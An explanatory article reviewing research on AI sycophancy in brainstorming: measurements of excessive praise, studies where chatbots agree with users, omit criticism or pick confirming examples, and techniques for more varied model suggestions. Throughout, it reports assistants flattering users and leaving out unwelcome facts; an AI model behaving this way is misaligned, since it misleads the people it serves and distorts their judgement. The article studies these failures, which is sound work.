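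In pairs of replies where the researchers had labelled only one as excessive, SyPr scored that one higher 92% of the time. Measuring only the amount of praise picked it out 85% of the time, and GPT-5.4 picked it out 70% of the time when asked to judge replies in context. A score for emotional validation did no better than chance, which is further evidence that validation and praise are different.

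Two schoolteachers who knew nothing about SyPr then labelled replies independently, and it matched their labels 84% of the time on the same test. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45). People can evidently recognise excessive praise, but they disagree about how much is excessive, so the ranking of subjects is more reliable than any single percentage.

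### What draws out more flattery

Asking "What do you think?" increased excessive praise in all four models, even though it is the natural question for someone who wants an honest verdict. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reports that Kim and Khashabi found more sycophancy when users framed a request as conversational feedback than as an evaluation task. It also cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that models trained to be warm and empathic are more sycophantic.

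Knowledge about the user has a similar effect. In a study by Jain, Park and colleagues, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without material from those conversations, and checked whether the replies suggested the user had done anything wrong. A short profile of the user, like those chatbots keep in memory, raised the rate of overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

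Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger test with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. Users' apparent openness to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it.

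Emotion can make an assistant leave out criticism even when it doesn't make it offer praise. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models first commented on each post as an account of someone else's behaviour, then replied to it as a message from the user. The replies to the user left out between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements made in the comments. Some of those judgements may be missing because the first prompt asked for comments, while the second contained only the post.

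The test of emotion avoids this problem because both versions came from the user. When the system prompt included the detail that the user had been feeling lonely, the share of critical judgements that disappeared rose by another 13 percentage points on average. Distress added 10 points and joy 8. In a separate set of posts about unpopular opinions, negative emotions mostly led models to avoid taking a position. When told the user had been angry, GPT-4o became 63 points more likely to drop its disagreement and take no side. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. A discouraged designer might get a thoughtful reply about the joy of play that doesn't mention falling bricks, and she would have less reason to be suspicious because the reply doesn't compliment her.

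These studies of memory and emotion measured agreement or a lack of criticism. Praise may not rise by the same amount, because models represent praise and agreement separately.

### Ideas of known quality

Few studies test assistants on business, research or creative ideas whose quality researchers have already established. Without knowing how good an idea is, it is hard to distinguish flattery from poor judgement, because a model that misses a flaw will praise the idea regardless of whose it is.

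Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test on creative writing in *Help Me Write a Story*. They took 326 short stories and made three damaged copies of each, by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or machine-translating the text into German and back ten times. Eight models, all now old, gave feedback on the stories, with instructions to call a story perfect if it had no problems. GPT-4 did so in 25% of its replies, but only 40% of the stories it called perfect were undamaged. Picking stories at random would have given 25%, since a quarter of them were undamaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro called a story perfect in 7% of its replies and was right about half the time.

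People who read a sample of the feedback found most of the suggestions correct, but the models often discussed small problems and missed the biggest one. They also praised stories that still had serious faults. This looks more like careless reading than flattery. The standard is also imperfect, because a story can still work without one of its sentences, and the readers often disagreed about whether a story was perfect.

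Models also overrate research papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared models' ratings with those of human reviewers and found that the models inflated ratings more for weak and middling papers than for strong ones. A model that gives almost everything a seven out of ten would produce this result without favouring weak work in particular. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested models on verified errors. The models missed the errors, gave inflated scores, and even described figures they hadn't been given. The author's identity made little difference, so deference to well-known names can't explain much of the inflation.

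The results for business ideas are more encouraging. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, reports that Csaszar and colleagues found that AI ratings of startup plans correlated positively with those of experienced investors. But the AI's ratings could still be too high across the board. If investors give three plans 3, 4 and 5 out of ten and a model gives them 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is perfect, yet all three founders are told their plans are good. The review warns that founders may mistake a detailed, coherent assessment for an objective one and do less to check it against customers and the market.

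## What agreement does to a person's search for better ideas

A toy designer who knows that her chatbot calls every idea brilliant can learn to ignore the praise. She will find it harder to correct for the examples an agreeable assistant leaves out. If she says that children love knocking things down, it can list three popular toys that fall over and omit the ones that failed. Every statement in that answer is true, and it may contain no compliments, but it gives her less reason to keep looking for a better idea.

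### Why examples that fit can mislead a perfect reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies this kind of selection using a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People had to discover a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, given that 2-4-6 followed it. Most guessed something like "increasing even numbers" and tested sets that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. The actual rule was "increasing numbers", so these tests kept succeeding and the guess looked better each time.

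Looking for cases that fit a guess is often a sensible way to test it, especially when the thing one is looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is correct but too narrow, because every case that fits the guess also fits the broader truth. If a designer thinks children want castles, when they would enjoy anything they can knock over, every castle she tests will succeed, and the tests won't reveal that other things would work too.

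Batista and Griffiths consider an assistant that picks the examples a user sees. They imagine a user who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying her belief in each hypothesis by how probable the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that her beliefs add up to 1. Her one mistake is to assume that the assistant picks its examples at random from all those that fit the true rule.

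Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is choosing between two rules and gives each a 50% chance. The narrow rule allows 10 triples. The broad rule allows 1,000, including those 10, and is the true one. She mentions the narrow rule, and the assistant obligingly draws one of its 10 triples. The narrow rule would produce that triple with a probability of 1/10 and the broad rule with a probability of 1/1,000, so

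belief in the narrow rule = (0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000) = 100/101, or about 99%.

A second triple of the same kind would take her to 99.99%. Her arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the triples are drawn at random. If they were, and the broad rule were true, a triple from such a small set would turn up only one time in a hundred. The assistant, however, would have picked from those 10 triples whichever rule was true.

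If the assistant had instead drawn its example at random from the 1,000 triples that fit the true rule, it would have refuted her guess 99% of the time, because 990 of them break her narrower rule. A user who knew that the assistant always picks triples to fit her guess would also avoid false confidence. She would see that the triple was equally likely under both rules and stay at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about users as a group. Suppose many users hold the same beliefs, and each tells the assistant one hypothesis, choosing it with a probability equal to their belief in it. The assistant then draws an example from whatever each user named. Averaged over everyone, belief in every hypothesis stays exactly where it was. In the case above, half the users name the narrow rule and end up 99% sure of it. The other half name the broad rule and see a triple that refutes the narrow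 one 99% of the time. The average belief in the narrow rule is therefore

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × (1% × 99% + 99% × 0%) = 50%.

The users as a group have learned nothing about which of the two rules is true, but almost all of them are now sure of one or the other. More rounds of examples make each user surer of the hypothesis she happened to start with.

### Five assistants and a hidden rule

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people online a version of Wason's puzzle in which the true rule was that all three numbers are even. Everyone saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. An assistant running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more triples, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The assistant had different instructions for each of five groups.

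| Assistant | How it chose the triples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No instructions on choosing | 5.9% |
| Confirming | To fit the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by 2" | 8.4% |
| Agreeable | No instructions on choosing, but told to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Disconfirming | To break the person's guess, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by 2" | 14.1% |
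| Random | From a fixed list of random even triples, whatever the guess | 29.5% |

People given random triples found the rule five times as often as people with the default assistant, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The other differences are much less certain. The researchers had predicted that people given disconfirming triples would do better than those given confirming ones, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). People given disconfirming triples did do better than those with the default assistant, but the difference was only just significant, and on a one-sided test.

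The effects on confidence were clearer. From the first rating to the last, confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming assistant and 5.4 with the default one, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming triples and by 56.8 with random ones. Even among people who never found the rule, it rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

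Most people who saw random triples failed too, but on average they became less confident in their guess. If they can keep searching, they are in a better position than someone who is wrong and slightly more confident than before, because that person has no reason to search further.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If most of those who left were stuck, the 29.5% success rate is too high. As a rough check, counting that 16.1% as failures would lower the rate to about 25%, still four times the default assistant's. Examples that keep contradicting a person's guess may also be tiresome enough to make them quit, which would be a drawback of the remedy.

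It is less clear why the default assistant behaved so much like the confirming one. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, or continue the conversation in line with what the user has said. Training that rewards agreement could strengthen either tendency.

### Why variety did more than contradiction

People given random triples found the rule about twice as often as people given triples chosen to prove them wrong. With roughly a hundred people in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be the experiment's most useful result for anyone designing a brainstorming partner.

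This is probably because a contradiction still depends on the person's guess. The triple 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2", but it fits "goes up in equal steps" and "increasing even numbers", so people can keep most of their guess by changing one detail. A random triple such as 40-6-18 breaks all three rules and has almost nothing in common with 2-4-6 except that its numbers are even.

Something similar could happen with the toy. If the chatbot objects that falling bricks could hurt a small child, the designer may switch to foam bricks and keep the castle. If it shows her a dozen successful toys of different kinds, she may notice that children like taking turns, and go back to her balancing game. The experiment didn't test anything like this, but ordinary searches for information provide related evidence.

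Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied people who looked things up on Google and ChatGPT. As Batista and Griffiths describe the problem, people tend to search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" depending on what they already believe, and don't realise that their query has slanted the results. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had little effect, but they were more willing to change their minds when the researchers changed a search engine and a chatbot to return broader results.

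Batista and Griffiths point out that their puzzle is abstract and low-stakes, and that in creative work, matching what the user already has in mind is often the right thing to do. A writer who asks for help with a story about a castle doesn't need evidence against the idea, and no hidden rule makes one story correct.

Brainstorming usually involves factual questions too, such as whether parents would buy the toy and whether anyone already sells one. The designer's enthusiasm doesn't change the answers, so the argument fully applies to these questions. It applies less well to the question of what else she could make, which has many good answers, so the experiment is better evidence that agreement makes people stop too soon than that it reduces the number of good ideas they could have had.

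### Students with the wrong diagnosis

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles developing an idea with an assistant. They asked 24 undergraduates, all beginners in machine learning, to improve two programs that poorly predicted whether people had high incomes and how good wines were, respectively. The researchers had planted four faults in each program, such as a few extreme measurements in the wine data. For each program, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1.

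Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. For both chatbots, another model compared the student's messages with the correct solutions and told the chatbot about any misconception it found. The corrective chatbot had no further instructions and usually explained the mistake. The researchers told the agreeable one to support the student's view.

On a scale where 0% is the faulty program and 100% is a version with all four faults fixed, students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot's result was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual scores varied widely, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant even with so few students.

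The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent, but the agreeable chatbot helped them carry out the mistaken ideas. One student suggested an irrelevant fix, received code for it and took this as a sign of being on the right track. The student then spent several turns repairing the code, and said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

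Correcting the student didn't always work either. Another student was sure that a program was not overfitting, which means matching its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones. When the chatbot said the program was overfitting, the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a lower rating for reliability, still convinced that it had been wrong.

Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Twelve saw no difference between the two, and five mentioned things like formatting or tone. Some blamed themselves. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because their own questions hadn't been open enough. Another said that when you are stuck in your own head, "you are following down the same path and don't notice". The students still rated the corrective chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative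 ideas, so they had noticed part of the effect but not its cause.

We can't infer much about everyday assistants from the size of the gap. The corrective chatbot had help from a model that had the answers, and no assistant has that help when the idea is a new toy. Some of the gap therefore comes from the quality of the advice, not from whether the chatbot agreed with the student. None of the students used a default chatbot either, so we can't tell where an ordinary assistant would fall between the two.

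In the pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students asked what was wrong with the code without offering a theory. An assistant can only agree with a view that the user has revealed, so a person who asks an open question before naming a favourite idea may avoid much of the problem.

### Conflicts and opinions

Most other experiments on agreement concern personal conflicts or political opinions. Their participants aren't trying to come up with ideas, so these experiments are indirect evidence about brainstorming, but they are much larger.

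In the best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared how often 11 models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Their main result is that the models did so "49% more often than humans". Read literally, that would mean that if people endorsed 39% of actions, the models endorsed about 58%.

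The 49 figure is in percentage points, so the relative difference is much larger. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that when users made everyday requests for advice, models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time on average and people did so 39% of the time. The models endorsed users more than twice as often. The 49 is probably an average of that 48-point gap and two other results. Models sided with 51% of the Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and they endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

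The percentages for everyday requests and for harmful or dishonest acts leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. Across all replies to the everyday requests, the models explicitly endorsed the user in 25% and objected in 3%, while people endorsed the user in 12% and objected in 19%. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be. The newest model in the test was GPT-5, so current assistants may behave differently.

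Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable in some conversations and unreasonable in others. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply about an imagined dispute.

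The agreeable version also usually left out the other person's point of view. Fewer than 10% of its messages mentioned it, while the critical version brought it up much more often. A person thinking about a quarrel needs that view, much as a designer needs to hear about the toys that failed.

The comparison did not include a neutral assistant. The critical version told people that they had behaved badly, so some of the difference may come from its criticism rather than from the other version's agreement. The researchers considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

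Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views on subjects such as gun control more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People who had talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Overrating their own intelligence could plausibly make people less willing to doubt an idea, though the experiments didn't test this.

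The last of the three experiments tested the effects of facts and validation separately. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, some of the chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated people's views or disagreed with them. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, and validation made the conversation enjoyable.

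That fits the results of the number puzzle, where an assistant instructed to be enthusiastic did no more harm than the default one. It also suggests that a developer could remove every compliment from an assistant and leave its effect on people's beliefs mostly unchanged, if it still chose facts to suit those beliefs.

### What people choose

People often prefer an assistant that agrees with them. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026; the title means roughly "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Hall and Hart asked 438 people to pick a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot. One chatbot validated the person's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

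People liked the validating chatbot more, but they felt they had learned more from the one that challenged them. They also wrote longer replies to it and explained their thinking more fully. Hall and Hart take this as a sign of deeper engagement. It may be, but people also write at length when they are defending themselves.

The table compares how people responded to the agreeable assistant in four of the studies.

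| Study | What people discussed | Response to the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | A past conflict of their own | Rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | Preferred it and chose it over a disagreeable one |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | A relationship problem of their own | Enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again |
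| Bo and colleagues | Faults in a prediction program | Rated it about the same for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment |

The preference shows up when people talk about their own behaviour or convictions, but not in the one study about solving a problem. Students fixing a program presumably want it to work, and they can see from its score whether it does. But the study had only 24 students, too few to rule out a modest preference, and the corrective chatbot was polite. Its replies could open with "Great idea" before explaining the mistake. We also don't know whether people treat a favourite idea more like a problem to solve or more like their own behaviour and convictions. A designer who has spent a month on her castle may react to criticism of it much as other people react to criticism of their politics.

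People who want an impartial opinion may have trouble recognising one. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In the live chats about conflicts, similar shares of people described the agreeable version (7%) and the critical version (8%) as objective. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports a similar finding from the University of Michigan, that people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. A user who compares chatbots to find an honest critic could therefore choose a flatterer without realising it.

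Many people don't need to look for an assistant that agrees with them, because the one they already have tends to. In Hall and Hart's experiment, the default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on how much people liked it, enjoyed the conversation and engaged. When Cheng and colleagues fed the conversations from their live experiment to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed users at rates close to those of the version instructed to agree. With the number puzzle, that makes three experiments, on quite different subjects, in which a default assistant resembled a deliberately agreeable one.

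Using an agreeable AI for a long time may also change how people feel about talking to each other. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Over time, agreeable AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The studies focused on close relationships. If the same thing happened with colleagues, a designer might take fewer of her ideas to the people most likely to find fault with them, but nobody has tested that yet.

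## Getting more varied suggestions from a model

The number puzzle suggests that a brainstorming partner may help more by offering varied suggestions than by objecting. A user can ask for variety in a prompt, which takes almost no effort. A developer can also change how the model selects words or reward varied answers during training. All of these methods can raise a diversity score, but a higher score doesn't always mean more useful ideas.

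### Asking for a list

The simplest way to get more varied suggestions is to ask for several at once. A model that has just written one coffee joke can avoid repeating it in the next line, but in a new conversation it has no record of the joke it told the last user.

Zhang and colleagues also ask the model to write a probability beside each answer, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". They call this verbalized sampling. They argue that each kind of request has its own most typical reply, which is one well-worn joke when someone asks for a joke, but a spread of jokes when someone asks for jokes with probabilities. That spread is close to the one the base model had before typicality bias narrowed it. The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, so they aren't measured frequencies.

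They tested this on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 30 answers to each request. The table gives the average diversity of the answers, where 100 would mean that their embeddings had nothing in common.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per conversation | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Tell another", turn by turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
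| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The paper's main result is that verbalized sampling makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request does. By these scores, a plain list provides 59 to 89% of that gain. Human raters saw a larger benefit from adding probabilities in some cases. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with direct requests, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with a list that included probabilities. For jokes, nearly all the gain came from the plain list, which raised the rating from 1.83 to 2.93, while adding probabilities raised it to 3.01.

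Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated the basic version slightly lower in quality than direct requests, by about four points on the smaller models and three on the larger ones, where typical scores were in the low sixties. Asking the model to reason first removed the loss on larger models. Very long lists also made the writing worse, so the researchers asked for only five answers at a time.

A user who wants more unusual answers can ask the model for unlikely ones, for example five responses that each have a probability below 0.01. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, responses became more diverse as this probability limit was lowered.

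Other work supports asking for a list more clearly than it supports asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time. A person can probably get most of the benefit by typing "give me ten different ideas."

### Personas, plans and other starting points

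A model asked for a list still tends to start with its usual ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways of changing where it starts, using GPT-4o and their task of inventing a product for college students. For most methods, they generated 2,000 ideas in 20 sessions and measured the diversity of a random 100, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas.

| Method | Diversity |
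|---|---|
| Students working without AI | 0.773 |
| A different persona in each session | 0.757 |
| A student's problem, with a new solution from the model | 0.739 |
| A different design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| Planning in steps | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before each request | 0.686 |
| Plain request | 0.679 |
| Making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

The personas were imaginary students, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. They closed about four-fifths of the gap in variety between the ideas from the plain request and those from real students. They did at least as well as the human-guided method, in which the model took the problem behind each of 100 student ideas and solved it another way. The sonnets hardly helped, so random text isn't enough. The starting point has to be relevant to the task, as working night shifts is to what a student might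 need.

Repeated refinement made the ideas less varied, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They gave the model 100 ideas and told it twice to make each one bolder. Many of the products ended up with scents. The model seems to have drawn on the same few features each time it was told to be bolder. Planning in steps also included an instruction to be bolder, but the model drafted ten ideas, compared them and changed them to be "more bold and different from each other". That comparison is probably why planning raised diversity slightly.

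Stranger prompts didn't reliably produce more varied ideas. The average similarity between ideas was 0.31 when all the personas were near-identical business students, 0.25 with a varied set of students, and 0.28 with outlandish characters such as a sentient cloud. For ideas from the real students, it was 0.22. Constraints worked best when they were extreme but physically possible, like fitting inside a walnut shell, and less well when they were impossible, like being made of solidified moonlight. The outlandish prompts did move the ideas further from what people had thought of, but those ideas tended to resemble each other.

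Personas can also make ideas more alike. In the same paper's reanalysis of business ideas that Boussioux and colleagues had collected from GPT-4, random personas raised average similarity from 0.47 to 0.56 for descriptions of unmet needs and from 0.56 to 0.62 for solutions. The model, task and personas all differed from those in the product study, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Advice to use personas is incomplete without a test of the particular personas.

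Pooling ideas from four companies' models gave a diversity of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students' score. Nguyen and colleagues also gained variety from a mixture. But three of the four models in the pool scored above 0.75 on their own, so most of the pool's advantage over GPT-4o came from using models that each gave more varied ideas. Newer models were not always more varied. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 0.495 because it kept suggesting desk organisers.

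Terwiesch and colleagues report only diversity for these pools, not the customer ratings they collected for their earlier ones, so we don't know whether the night-shift nurse's products would sell as well as the ordinary ones.

*Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) develops the persona approach further in a tool for visual designers. Each of the tool's 1,000 simulated people has a demographic profile drawn from census data and an invented life story. The designer writes a brief and interview questions, such as "What matters most to you in a bedroom?" Each persona answers in character. The tool then generates an image, evaluates it against that persona's answers and revises it up to five times.

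Personas also refine images, but each does so towards its own tastes, so the images are less likely to converge on one idea of boldness. The personas' images were more varied than a generic assistant's, according to both a computed measure and people's judgement. Open-ended questions produced more variety than detailed ones. The simulated groups still showed only part of the variety found in comparable groups of real people. Sixteen creative professionals who tried the tool said it showed them directions they hadn't anticipated, but it also risks stereotyping. Images from a persona described as an elderly widow may reflect the model's stereotype of what elderly widows like, which a designer could mistake for research.

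*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing languages across a model's samples raises the limit on how varied its answers can be and broadens the cultural knowledge and values they cover.

### Borrowing methods from human creativity

*IDEAFix* tested whether designers' techniques for escaping fixation also work on models, using 25 prompts. Two were plain requests for solutions. Most of the others gave step-by-step instructions based on established methods, including brainstorming, design thinking and TRIZ, a system for inventive problem-solving. Four were written specifically for language models. The researchers combined the prompts with 81 briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or improving the way people buy train tickets online, and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast.

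Overall, the elaborate methods did no better than short instructions to avoid the obvious. One of the short prompts asked the model to "go outside conventional categories of ideas". The table compares a few of the 25 prompts. Novelty is an idea's distance from the nearest idea that the plain prompts produced, and variety is its distance from the nearest other idea in the same list.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty | Variety within the list |
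|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Best of the prompts written for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.460 |
| Best TRIZ version | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.465 |
| Lowest-scoring design-thinking version | 13.9 | 0.464 | 0.448 |

Short lists tend to score higher in the last column, because each idea's nearest neighbour is usually further away in a list of nine than in a list of 24, even if the model draws on the same range of ideas. The fairest comparison is therefore between the first two rows, whose lists are about the same length. There, the special prompt produced modest gains of 12% in novelty and 6% in variety.

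According to the paper's main text, every prompt based on a creativity method beat the plain ones. But according to its appendix, design thinking and two other methods struggled to do so, and in the table one version scored slightly below a plain request. No people rated the ideas, so we don't know whether the more novel ones were any good.

Adding an unexpected adjective to the brief, especially a negative one, also made ideas more novel and rarer, though the ideas within each list became more alike. The five models' ideas still overlapped heavily, which suggests that a prompt can shift a model's ideas within the range the models share more easily than it can move them outside it. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings similarly raised measured spread more clearly than the number of distinct ideas.

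### Generating away from the usual answer

A user who tells a model to avoid obvious ideas has to guess what those ideas would have been. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a tool that shows the model's usual answers and then steers it away from them. They call this semantic repulsion.

The tool first sends the user's request to the model 12 times and discards exact duplicates. It turns each remaining answer into an embedding e, scaled to length 1, and finds their centre:

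c = Σeᵢ / ‖Σeᵢ‖

The centre, c, is the sum of the answers' embeddings, scaled back to length 1. The distance from the centre to an answer with embedding e is 1 − e·c. The user sees the answers on a two-dimensional map, with a yellow zone where they crowd together, and can place their own draft on it. The user then sets the strength of the repulsion, λ, from 0 to 1.5 with a slider.

One might expect the tool to subtract the centre from whatever it writes next, but it works less directly. It runs two models side by side, Qwen2.5-7B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model gives every possible next token a score before converting the scores into probabilities, and the tool combines the two sets:

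new score = main model's score − λ × small model's score

The small model gives high scores mostly to commonplace continuations, so a word that both models score highly loses more points than a word that only the larger one scores highly. The invented scores below show how this could change the end of "time is a …". A word that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely.

| Next word | Main model | Small model | New score, λ = 1.2 |
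|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| sculptor | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| carburettor | −5 | −12 | 9.4 |

Repulsion changes "river" from 2.7 times as likely as "sculptor" to about a quarter as likely. But "carburettor" becomes more likely than both, because the small model gives it a very negative score, and subtracting that score adds a large bonus. Khan and Wester found this problem when they tested the subtraction alone. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, rose from about 5 to about 54,000, and the output was incoherent.

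The full tool therefore excludes any token whose probability under the main model is below a set minimum, which is 0.3% for creative writing. This rules out "carburettor", whose initial probability is about 0.003%. The tool also lowers the scores of words from overused phrases. For creative writing it takes these phrases from the 12 samples, and for brainstorming it starts from a fixed list of marketing clichés such as "game changer".

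Khan and Wester report that strong repulsion increases semantic diversity by 85% in creative writing, 119% in brainstorming and 167% in technical explanations. These figures measure the answers' distance from the centre, which rose from 0.27 to 0.50 in creative writing. But ten answers could all move away from the centre and still be close to one another, so the distance among the answers is a better test of variety. In creative writing, that distance rose only from 0.40 to 0.49, or about 23%. In a separate test with brainstorming requests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.40 as the slider went from 0 to 1.2. The answers did spread out, but by less than the reported gains suggest, and the measure can't separate new ideas from new wording. Across all three kinds of task, the answers' similarity to the request also fell from 0.56 to 0.48.

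Sixteen regular users of AI compared answers from the tool with ordinary ones, without knowing which was which. They rated the strongly repelled answers more useful (3.6 against 3.1 out of 5) and more coherent (3.9 against 3.5). The difference in originality, which the tool is meant to increase, could have been due to chance. Each system supplied only one answer per task, so a few answers that happened to be good could account for much of the result.

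Before anyone explained the map, only four of the 16 participants understood that the yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A label reading "common" might fix that. Several participants liked seeing the common answers but wanted to avoid them without the model's help. That approach would suit people who don't want a machine to come up with original ideas for them.

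Both models were small and old by 2026, and a stronger model might need less repulsion or respond to it differently. The method also needs both models' scores for every token, so a person using an ordinary chatbot can't apply it.

### Rewarding difference during training

All these methods work around a model's tendencies, but a developer can change the tendencies themselves by changing the reward used in training. Ordinary preference training scores each answer separately, so a model that suggests a castle ten times gets the same reward for the tenth as for the first. To encourage variety, the developer can draw several answers to the same request and make the reward for each depend on the others.

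Suppose a model answers the fan-and-brick request with either castles, rated 8 out of 10 for quality, or balancing games, rated 7 (the numbers are invented). If training rewards only quality, it pushes the model towards castles. If it instead rewards quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that offer a different idea, the result changes. In a group with three castles and one balancing game, only one of the other three answers differs from any given castle, so each castle scores 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7. All three differ from the balancing game, so it scores 7 × 1 = 7, and training makes balancing games more common.

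Balancing games lose their advantage as they become more common. If p is the share of castles in a large group, a castle earns 8(1 − p) and a balancing game earns 7p. The two are equal when p is 8/15, so training settles at about 53% castles and 47% balancing games. The model still suggests castles, the better idea, slightly more often, but it keeps suggesting balancing games too.

When quality is multiplied by difference, a nonsensical answer with a quality of zero earns no reward, however unusual it is. Adding a bonus for difference would reward that answer for being strange. Multiplying still depends on how the developer decides whether two answers differ. If the developer compares embeddings, the model can earn the reward by describing the same castle in different words.

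Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of list prompts appears above, worked out a similar score and used it to train a system that chooses between models. Their score, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of every distinct answer and divides by the most that a set of that size could earn:

coverage = (sum of the distinct answers' quality) / (number of answers × highest possible quality)

Five toy castles that each rate 9 out of 10 count as one answer, so together they score 9 out of a possible 50, or 18%. Five different toys that each rate 6 score 30 out of 50, or 60%.

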